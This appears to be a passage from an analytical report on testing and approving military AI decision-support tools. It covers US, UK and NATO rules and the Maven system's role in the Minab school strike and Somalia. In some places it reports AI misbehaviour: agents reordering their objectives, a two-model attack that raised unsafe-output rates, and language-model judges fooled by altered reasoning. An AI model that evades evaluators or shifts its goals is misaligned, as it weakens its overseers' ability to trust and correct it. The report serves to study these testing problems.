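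Accreditation for one use doesn't carry over to another. A simulation that predicts travel times well may model ambushes poorly. Connecting two accredited simulations also requires a new check, because one might assume dry roads and the other rain. The war game used to test COA-GPT may be useful for developing a planner, but its scores wouldn't count as operational evidence unless the game were accredited for that use.

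Narrow claims are easier to support than broad ones. Checking a truck's weight against a bridge's limit takes correct data and simple arithmetic, but claiming that the convoy will survive requires a validated model of the enemy.

### What AI agents do to the argument

Richard and colleagues examined 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They then worked out what the practices assume about the system under test, and found eight assumptions in four groups. AI agents weaken all eight:

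| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behavior into classes and test examples of each | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that guards the main attack are both "reassignments" |
| Specifiability | They know the kinds of input in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | New tools and agents can join after the test |
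| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early differences affect later steps, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behavior without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent can reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help predict the whole | One agent's text becomes another agent's input |
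| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents work fast, delegate tasks and change their behavior |

An experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt illustrates the composability problem. An attacker obtained unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time when using either of two models alone, but 43 percent of the time when combining them. These rates don't transfer to military planning, because a planning staff isn't trying to misuse its own tool, but they show that a system can score badly even when each of its parts scores well.

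Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support, at least as methods improve. Three address specifiability: the agent has a limited role and setting, testers can recognize a bad sequence of steps even if the final answer looks fine, and software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect. For example, a resupply agent might be allowed to plan only truck convoys in one region. Testers could see from its log whether it had consulted the bridge database, and a checker would block any overweight truck. The checker is probably the most useful of these measures, because the 1 percent claim then depends mainly on the checker and its data, which are easier to test than a language model.

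Another three claims address stability: that testers can tell a real change in behavior from ordinary variation, that they can find its cause and judge whether it was justified, and that corrections reach every part of the system in time. For example, if an analyst deletes a false report that a bridge is open, the agent must also discard its summary of the report and revise any plans that rely on either.

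The remaining four claims concern groups of agents. The first is that testers have evidence about the assembled system and can explain where its behavior differs from what tests of the parts showed. The second is that they can observe and test the messages between agents. The third is that they can trace failures to their origin, and the fourth is that they can detect new capabilities or goals that appear only in the group. To check the third claim, testers could insert a wrong fuel figure into one agent's message and follow it through the other agents' plans.

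Testers can use a language model to judge an agent's log, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing the agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They therefore consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting logs than to certifying a system.

The review identifies supervisability as a problem but doesn't assess how to solve it. Assessing solutions would require experiments with people, which were outside its scope, and a measured baseline for the agent's behavior. This leaves one of the most important questions about a decision-support system unanswered. Trials with planted errors, like those described in the previous section, could provide some of the missing evidence.

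The review also covers only public documents, so classified programs may already have solved some of the problems. Richard and colleagues didn't test any military system and mostly inferred the effects of agents from how agents work. Many of the methods they recommend haven't been tested in command and control either. Their list is a good guide to what a tester should ask, but it isn't evidence that a particular agent fails.

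### What happens to old evidence after a change

If a supplier replaces the language model in the resupply tool, the 300 clean trials were run on a version the unit no longer uses. Tests of the bridge checker still apply if its code and data are the same and every plan still passes through it. Results on which routes the old model tended to choose, or how often it omitted a fuel stop, don't apply to the new one. An assurance case that links each piece of evidence to a component makes it easier to decide which tests to repeat.

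Running the old and new models on the same missions is the most efficient way to compare them. Miller recommends comparing scores question by question, which removes some of the variation caused by differences in difficulty. Testers should also check which missions had different results. Both models might break a limit in three of 1,000 missions, but if the new model's failures all involve night convoys, staff who have learned to watch for the old model's mistakes may miss them. Testers also need some new missions, because developers may have tuned the new model to the old ones.

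A new data feed can invalidate results even if the model stays the same, so testers need to repeat the checks for timing, location errors and double counting before they rerun the planning tests.

Memory is harder to manage because it can change every day. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as it was when tested and regularly giving it a sample of live missions. If the copy and the system in use start to produce different plans, accumulated memory may be the cause. But the comparison doesn't show which plan is better, and it can miss a change in the world that makes both systems wrong in the same way.

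The assurance case should therefore include an expiry date and a list of events that invalidate it sooner, such as a new model, a new region or an unusual number of failures. It should also name who must act when this happens. Richard and colleagues mention a practice from medical-device regulation in which a plan approved in advance permits a limited range of changes. For the resupply tool, such a plan might allow updated road maps, but not a new language model, without a full retest.

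Monitoring catches some of the remaining problems, but it takes time. Suppose a unit makes 20 plans a day and reviews the tool if at least seven of 300 plans break a limit. If the true failure rate is still 1 percent, the unit has about a 3 percent chance of starting an unnecessary review. If the rate has tripled to 3 percent, the unit has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. But collecting 300 plans takes 15 days, and at the higher rate the tool will produce about nine bad plans in that time. That may be tolerable if a checker or an officer stops them before any truck leaves.

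Introducing the tool in stages limits the harm its errors can do while evidence accumulates. The tool can first run in the background, where its plans are compared with the staff's but not used. It can then advise one unit, with an officer checking every plan, before other units receive it. At 20 missions a day, a background trial would produce 300 cases in 15 days. These cases would provide less evidence than 300 independent trials because they share the same roads and weather, and they wouldn't show how people respond to the tool's advice.

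Official guidance recognizes the need for continued testing. According to the Department of Defense's AI testing guidebook, earlier results are harder to generalize from when a system's configuration changes rapidly, but the first edition left the problems specific to generative AI to later editions. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the core rules for buying military software support continuous testing but are less specific about how to accept a system whose performance varies. Supplementary guidance covers acceptance in more detail.

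### Fielding early or waiting

In a January memo to senior Pentagon leaders on its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) argues for early fielding. It states that "speed wins" and calls for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" and plans to measure success through continuous field experiments, with feedback "within days not years". Hegseth said that barriers in testing and other areas are now treated as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

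There are good reasons to adopt a tool quickly. Human staffs also make mistakes, and in DASH 3 fewer than half of the operators' options were valid. A unit that waits a year for a better tool will keep making those mistakes. Some problems appear only in use, when the tool has to handle real data and an enemy who adapts. If a new model arrives every few months, a test that takes a year will describe an outdated version.

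But people learn about a tool from using it only if they find out when it was wrong. If a truck can't cross a bridge, the driver reports it the same day. If a strike hits the wrong building, the video may look like video of a successful strike, and it may take weeks for anyone to discover the mistake. The memo requires measurements of deployment speed, usage and mission impact. Measuring speed and usage can't reveal such errors, and measuring mission impact can do so only if someone checks what was actually hit.

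Kaur offers a way to weigh the harm of wrongly fielding a tool against the harm of delaying it unnecessarily. Suppose a commander thinks a tool's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent, and considers only the lower rate acceptable. If wrongly fielding the tool would be twice as bad as an unnecessary delay, 138 trials without a failure are enough to justify using it. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the commander needs 915. If an unnecessary delay would be worse than wrongly fielding the tool, the better choice is to use it immediately, without trials.

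The memo comes close to this last position for military AI in general, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". That may well be right for resupply plans that an officer can check and a driver can abandon. It is much less convincing for strike recommendations, where a mistake can kill civilians and may be hard to detect. Applying one rule to both uses would either delay useful tools or allow dangerous ones to be used.

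Faster testing would reduce the conflict. If an expert needs ten minutes to check a plan, checking 3,000 plans takes 500 hours. Three experts working full time would need about a month, which is all the time allowed for a new model. An automatic checker can check the same plans against bridge weight and fuel limits in far less time, so the experts can examine the plans that require judgment. An army that wants new models every month therefore has to build its test missions, checkers and accredited simulations before the models arrive.

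## Who must test and approve these systems

In the US, several offices share the job of testing decision-support systems and deciding whether units may use them. The Pentagon wrote its testing rules for AI mainly for models like those that find launchers in drone video, and the rules largely do not cover the language models that draft plans.

### From developmental testing to approval

Developmental testing comes first. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says this testing aims to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. For example, company engineers and government testers might measure how often a vision model finds a launcher at the specified range. Operational testing then examines whether typical users can do their job with the complete system in realistic conditions. Each military service has its own agency to run operational tests independently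 of the people who built the system.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the most important of these tests. According to POGO, a watchdog group, Congress created the office in 1983 after inadequately tested weapons, such as the M16 rifle, had failed in combat.

| Who | Task | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Runs the program and its developmental tests | A version that fails those tests |
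| Operational test agency | Tests the system with typical users | Nothing directly, but it reports the results |
| DOT&E | Approves test plans for programs on its oversight list and reports to Congress | A test plan it considers inadequate |
| Milestone decision authority | Decides whether the program moves to its next stage | The program |
| Authorizing official | Decides whether the system is secure enough for a military network | Its use on that network |

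DOT&E can reject a plan for a test, but it only advises on whether to field the system. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that its advice is often unfavorable. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could judge that year, it found four (36 percent) fully effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, the drop could be due to chance, but even at the long-term rate, almost half of the systems had significant problems when DOT&E evaluated them. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, DOT&E couldn't fully judge the system because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data.

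The law requires operational testing before a major weapon goes into mass production. That works for rifles, but software has no comparable stage, because a system like Maven can gain thousands of users without any manufacturing.

The authorizing official has the most direct veto over software, but that veto is based on security, and a secure system can still mislabel a water tanker as a launcher.

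### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The main US rules for operational tests of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024. They apply to AI-enabled systems however the department buys them, including fast-track programs. The manual distinguishes four sets of data:

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
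| Validation | Checking how well it learns and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Yes, they share it with testers |
| Independent test | Measuring it on examples developers have never had | No |

"Validation" has a narrower meaning in machine learning than in military testing, so a model can do well on its validation data and still be unfit for use in war.

The independent set matters most. It must share no examples with the other three, represent real operations, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. The ordinary test set may come from the same source as the training data, so a model trained on desert images can do well on it and still fail in snow or jungle.

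An independent test set loses value with use. If testers tell a developer after each round which images the model got wrong, the developer can fix those cases without improving the model overall. The manual suggests expanding the set over time, which helps if the new images stay secret. Testers can also report only the total score and the conditions in which the model did badly.

The manual treats tests of the model alone as optional, listing what they "may include". They can measure how the model's performance changes during training, or check whether a second training run on the same data produces a noticeably different model. The manual also requires tests of the model inside the complete system, covering how it interacts with other components and users and what happens when it makes a mistake. Testers must also consider whether compressing the model to run on a smaller computer, such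 as one aboard a drone, has made it worse.

For tests with users, the manual calls for measuring accuracy, response time, workload and how often the system does something nobody intended. It also mentions cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could show, for example, whether an officer who reviews forty proposed strikes an hour is too tired to check them. But the manual sets no pass mark, such as a maximum share of wrong labels. Each program has to set its own, and if it sets a low one, a poor system can pass.

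### What the manual leaves out

The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI (including language models) and "other advanced types of AI", and states that it will be updated once test procedures for them mature. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its policies and manuals, but announced no new procedures for generative AI. In August, War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reported that the office had not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The exclusion therefore seems to have lasted at least until then.

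The Department of Defense's developmental testing guidebook of February 2025 fills only part of this gap. A planning system that combines several kinds of software would fall under different guidance for each:

| Part of the system | Manual 5000.101 | Developmental guidebook |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and conventional optimization | Not its focus | Standard software testing is enough |
| Vision model trained on labeled images | Covered | Covered |
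| Planner trained by reinforcement learning | Excluded | Introduced, with more to come |
| Language model or AI agent | Excluded | Specific problems left to later editions |

Some of the guidebook's general advice is still useful for language models. The guidebook recommends involving testers early, while developers can still change the design, and writing requirements that a test can check, such as "finds 90 percent of launchers in snow, with at most one false alarm per ten square kilometers". It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software. Engineers might use these methods to prove that no plan can reach an officer without passing the bridge-weight checker, even if they cannot prove that a language model always writes safe plans.

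The manual makes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for issuing further guidance on testing AI. In March 2026, the department was still looking for some of the basic tools. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes the Mystic Depot project, which asked companies for software to test AI models and for methods of writing military benchmarks. Some of the tests would measure whether people and AI together do better than either alone. The published DASH results don't include that comparison.

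War on the Rocks reports that the Defense Department still relies on vendors' benchmarks and that no Pentagon office can independently evaluate generative AI at the necessary scale. On May 1, the department increased the number of companies whose frontier models may run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 models to evaluate a year, or about one every 11 days.

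### Directive 3000.09 and decision support

Directive 3000.09 sets stricter rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it aims to minimize failures that could lead to unintended attacks. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the last update that the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Instead, developers must pass a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

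*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version of the Department of Defense directive that took effect in January 2023, kept this approach. It requires realistic testing and a design that lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Commanders and operators must also use the weapons with care and follow the law of war, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

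A tool that recommends a target and waits for an officer to order the strike doesn't need the senior review, but a small software change could alter that. If a new version launched the strike automatically unless the officer objected within 30 seconds, it would count as an autonomous weapon, even with the same screen, model and data. The directive's definition includes weapons that act on their own while an operator can override them.

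Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on how people are told to use it rather than on its technology. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A buyer should therefore ask what the software can technically do without approval and who can change that setting.

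On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS. The deadline for the update was September 3. Just Security describes it as pending, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether it has been replaced. Congress may also act. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on one set of proposals, but a committee vote doesn't make them law.

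### Which requirements the Pentagon can waive

Only Congress can change the laws that created DOT&E and require operational testing. The Pentagon's directives and manuals also bind its staff, but the department can rewrite them or grant exceptions. For systems on its oversight list, DOT&E approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101. Guidebooks are only advisory, and promises in a press release, such as the pledge of "rigorous testing" for Agent Network, do not require any particular test.

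These differences became more important in January 2026, when Hegseth announced a team to remove barriers to AI, including those in testing. According to the Department of War's account, the team can waive requirements that don't come from law. Manual 5000.101's requirement for an independent dataset is a department rule, so the team could presumably waive it. Some rules surely deserve waiving. If one headquarters has approved a system's security, a second may gain little by spending a year repeating the paperwork. But if the team waives an accuracy test, nobody will have the result.

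An assurance case should list every waiver, who granted it and what evidence replaces the missing test. Otherwise, an officer who receives an approved tool may assume it passed tests that were waived.

### The cuts to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian positions from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order also ended contractor support within seven days, and staffing had risen to 45 positions by September.

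According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, Hegseth justified the changes by citing an internal review that had found some functions redundant or not required by law. He also expected the changes to save $300 million a year and get systems to troops faster. In November, he described the broader policy as increasing risk in buying weapons "in order to decrease operational risk". As with early fielding in general, this works only if someone finds the faults soon after fielding.

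The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had to take on more programs, some of them outside their expertise. A halted contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

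The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense reports that the list had 173 programs before another 90 were removed, but DOT&E's own report confirms that 173 remained at the end of September. The cuts don't explain every removal, since some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per civilian employee rose from about 2.5 to 3.8. This ratio is rough because it counts administrative staff but not military personnel or contractors.

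The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that the cuts make it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortfalls will reach troops. They have an interest in the size of their office, and GAO didn't identify any such weapon. Their warning is still plausible, because an office with fewer experts will probably find fewer faults, and an audit wouldn't show the faults that nobody found.

Two details are particularly relevant to AI. The reorganization closed the unit that handled policy and emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active programs on a fast-track buying route. GAO made no formal recommendations, but in its letter to Congress it asked whether the law should explicitly require oversight of such programs.

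The office's work is now harder for outsiders to follow. On July 30, 2026, it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was meant to strengthen operational security, while POGO argues that it appears to break laws on public reporting. On August 17, the files were still online for anyone who knew their web addresses, but the link to the current oversight list required a military access card. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that two members of Congress wrote to Hegseth on August 12, asking him to justify the cuts and the restrictions.

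### What changes for Maven

DOT&E's March 2026 annual report has no program review of Maven, and Maven isn't on the oversight list of September 30, 2025. The list includes related systems, such as TITAN, an Army system for processing targeting data, and the software in the Air Force's air operations centers. Maven seems to meet at least one criterion for inclusion, since it enables a critical combat mission.

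Maven's best-known accuracy figures come from evaluations at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and other test results may be classified. But an evaluation at a headquarters that uses the system is no substitute for a public assessment by an independent office.

Maven's legal status was also unusual until 2026 because it had grown quickly without becoming a formal acquisition program. On March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a "program of record" by the end of September. Such a program has its own place in the budget and a responsible office. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

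The order moved most responsibility for Maven from NGA, the agency that analyzes satellite images, to a program office under the chief digital and AI officer. It also made the undersecretary for research and engineering Maven's authorizing official. That undersecretary already reviews developmental test strategies, and the undersecretary's organization includes both the team that can waive testing rules and Maven's new program director. A single chain of command may speed up repairs, but it makes an outside check by DOT&E more valuable.

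Becoming a program of record doesn't automatically put Maven on DOT&E's list, nor does it extend Manual 5000.101 to Maven's language models. The vision model that marks a launcher might have to pass a test on independent data, while the language model that summarizes reports about the same launcher would have no equivalent requirement.

The transition was still unsettled in August, when an official said the department was continuing "to evaluate programmatic options" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). The department had requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access. In November, the AI office got a new name, SIO. Experts urged it to share as much with the public as it had under its old name (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

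A buyer or member of Congress can check whether the promised standards exist by asking for Maven's approved test strategy. That document should list the version under test, the independent test data and the officials who can halt deployment.

### The UK and NATO

The UK's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover AI across the ministry, from office software to weapons, so they apply to a planning tool even if it never controls a weapon. The first part is a directive that staff must follow, although it isn't an act of Parliament.

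The UK's JSP 936 requires each major defense organization to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance. Project teams assess the ethical risks and gather evidence that the system is safe and reliable and that people can control it. The greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it, and the most serious cases can go to ministers. JSP 936 is clearer than the US system about who signs off on a language model that drafts plans. But like the US manual, it doesn't set a general pass mark for accuracy, so its value depends on how demanding the responsible officials are.

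In 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to detect and stop unintended behavior. These are political commitments, and each country still tests and approves its own systems. In 2022, NATO set up a review board to help turn the principles into practical standards.

NATO itself has to decide whether to approve the systems it buys for its own headquarters. In 2025, it acquired a version of Maven for its operational command, about six months after setting out the requirement. US test results could support the use of that version, but only for the parts it shares with the US one. NATO's version may have different data feeds, language models and users, and a British officer working with it may have to follow national rules that an American colleague doesn't.

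## What use in war has shown: Minab and Somalia

DOT&E has published no review of Maven, so outsiders have to judge the system largely by strikes that went wrong. The best documented of these strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war.

Most of the evidence about the causes of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg published two long investigations, and the second drew on people directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Los Angeles Times carried both, as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Many other outlets retold these stories, which makes the account look better confirmed than it is.

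The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry into the school strike by November 26, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the inquiry, and its results went to the command in April. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

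### The strike and the death toll

At least two missiles hit the school late in the morning, no more than half an hour after it first told parents it was closing. Reuters analyzed videos and satellite images and found that at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile had struck the cluster of buildings, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Trump disputes this, and said in June, "I don't think it was us."

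Early death tolls were higher than later ones, which are more reliable because they rest on identified people. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In July, Reuters was still quoting Iranian officials' figure of more than 175 dead. By then, the local prosecutor had lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian deaths, lists at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. Another part of its record gives a minimum of 152, under stricter rules for confirming names from independent sources.

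### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show that the school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but was later walled off from it. The wall went up about a decade ago, according to an Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amnesty International dates it to between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website. Admiral Cooper did not mention the separation when he told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base.

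The rest of the story depends more on unnamed sources, who told Bloomberg that an analyst examining possible targets in 2019 noticed the changes and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database. It isn't clear whether the remark called the building a school. Bloomberg's sources described remarks about changes at the site, while the New York Times reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

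The database, called MIDB, has well-established weaknesses. It dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering updates by hand. GAO criticized its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, and its replacement is years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one wrong entry can put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

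Targeting officials also used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years, according to the New York Times. That can't be the whole explanation, because pictures taken in 2019 would have shown the wall and the playground. Either the pictures were older than that or nobody examined them for signs of civilian use.

### What Maven did

People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the Minab site was entered into Maven with its old military label, and that Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. People had therefore mistaken the school for a naval base years earlier, and the error did not originate in Maven. How much the software contributed to the recommendation is unknown. Military Times reported that Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes, but this doesn't establish what Claude did with the Minab site.

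Officials were clearer about Maven's effect on speed. They said staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included checking that the targets fit the operation's objectives, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes before the attack on Iran.

The same officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They couldn't explain where this expectation came from. A Palantir spokesperson said that no evidence points to a fault in the company's software, and that Palantir isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

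Both accounts may be right. If Maven had no check for outdated records, the software could work as specified while its users relied on a safeguard that didn't exist. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract terms.

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible before the war, although it doesn't show that Palantir had agreed to provide one. Nobody has published how many bad targets the new functions catch, how many they miss or how often they raise a false alarm.

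CNN's reporting makes a missing alert a less likely explanation for the strike. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" (CNN, carried by KEYT). The warnings may have been in a different system from Maven, so that Maven's users never saw them. They may also have been too common to help anyone choose which targets to recheck. The published accounts don't show whether either was the case.

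### The checks that people shortened or skipped

The military had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed, according to The New Indian Express. When US intelligence began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, the critical ones alone took more than a year. Central Command couldn't have updated its whole list to that standard in a few days. It could have attacked fewer targets, started later or accepted that some records might be wrong.

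US doctrine gives commanders the option of target vetting, in which officials examine new images and any disagreements about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

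Specialists in preventing civilian harm didn't review the site either. This was partly because Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials had also decided not to involve the team in planning. These details also come from unnamed officials. Such reviews had become routine, though they weren't mandatory. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists teams that advise on the civilian environment and the use of multiple intelligence sources among the improvements US forces had made in recent years.

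Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review would have saved the school. The school had its own website, so a specialist mapping the area would have had a fair chance of finding it, but only with enough time.

### Bad data, haste or too much trust in software

Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had fed outdated data into Maven. That explanation is partly convincing because a handwritten target list based on the same database would have included the same site. Serious targeting errors also happened long before Maven, as in 1991, when the US mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 civilians. But bad data doesn't explain why the later checks failed.

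Haste helps to explain that. In NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under President Biden, says that rushing to hit planned targets is different from rushing to hit targets that appear during combat, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. Soldiers under fire may have no time to recheck a building, but the US chose when to attack Minab.

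The evidence for over-reliance is weaker. It is consistent with research on automation bias, but the officials didn't say how many staff were affected or describe a specific check that someone skipped because of Maven.

The investigators described an accumulation of smaller errors, which is probably the best explanation, although some errors mattered more than others. A corrected database entry would probably have kept the school off the target list. Removing Maven alone might not have, but Maven most likely contributed by making the pace of the attacks possible. A slower process would probably have forced commanders to attack fewer targets on the first day.

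### Which tests could have exposed the failures

A test of Maven's recommendations alone might have missed the whole problem. If a record labels a building as a naval facility, software that recommends attacking naval facilities will recommend attacking it. Most of the useful tests would have had to include the database, the staff and the commanders:

| Failure | Test that could have exposed it | Who could have fixed it |
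|---|---|---|
| The database listed a school as a military site | Compare a random sample of old records with recent images | The agencies that keep the records |
| The 2019 remark never reached the database | Enter a correction in the same tool and see whether it reaches the target list | The agencies that run the two systems |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Run an exercise with a realistic deadline and count how many warnings people act on | Commanders |
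| Staff expected Maven to catch bad intelligence | Plant an outdated record and see whether Maven or its users catch it | Palantir and the Pentagon |
| Review time shrank | Increase the number of targets per hour and count the planted errors that staff catch | Commanders |
| No civilian-harm specialist saw the site | Review the same targets with and without specialists | The Pentagon's leaders |

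Only the missing check for bad intelligence clearly concerns Maven's own functions. Even there, training users to check the age of each record themselves might have been enough.

A fault can go unfixed even after someone finds it. GAO had warned about MIDB more than five years before the strike. Even a very accurate process makes mistakes at this scale. If a staff identifies 99.9 percent of targets correctly, on average a list of 1,000 will contain one wrong target and a list of 13,000 will contain 13.

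### Early use in Somalia

Minab is a single strike, so it can't show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines Somalia, where the US has fought the armed group al-Shabab for years. Maven arrived at a base for US special forces there in December 2017, after its developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars published with The Intercept on November 18, found that civilian harm increased when Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it.

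Airwars has unusually long records for such a comparison. Its database, *US Forces in Somalia*, covers 302 declared US actions since 2007 and 99 incidents in which civilians were allegedly harmed. Airwars estimates that declared or likely US actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians. However, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019. If the two groups searched for deaths in different ways, that difference may explain some of the change over time.

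A bigger problem is that Maven wasn't the only change. In 2017, the Pentagon made drone strikes easier to approve, let lower-level commanders authorize them and reduced the required certainty about civilian casualties, according to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026). These changes could have increased civilian deaths without any AI. Strikes also became far more frequent, with 48 during President Obama's eight years in office and 63 in 2019 alone, according to counts cited by Common Dreams.

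The US also began striking the Somali branch of the Islamic State in November 2017, a month before Maven arrived, but this change in targets probably explains little. By January 2025, the US had struck that group only 15 times and al-Shabab at least 213 times, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026).

The number of strikes matters when comparing civilian deaths before and after a tool is introduced. Suppose 20 strikes kill four civilians before the tool arrives, and 60 strikes kill nine afterward. Total deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.20 to 0.15. The lower rate does not mean that the tool saved lives. If the tool found the targets for the 40 extra strikes, it may have helped cause the extra deaths.

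A better comparison would match strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, in the same period and under the same rules. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. Maven plausibly did harm, since more than half of its detections in its first Somali deployment were wrong. But crews who saw that many mistakes may have ignored it.

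Shabibi also describes a Syrian case with a more direct link between the software and civilian harm. During the 2019 raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Under a standard detection test, this would count as a success for Maven because there was a vehicle, but the test would not measure whether the people inside posed a threat.

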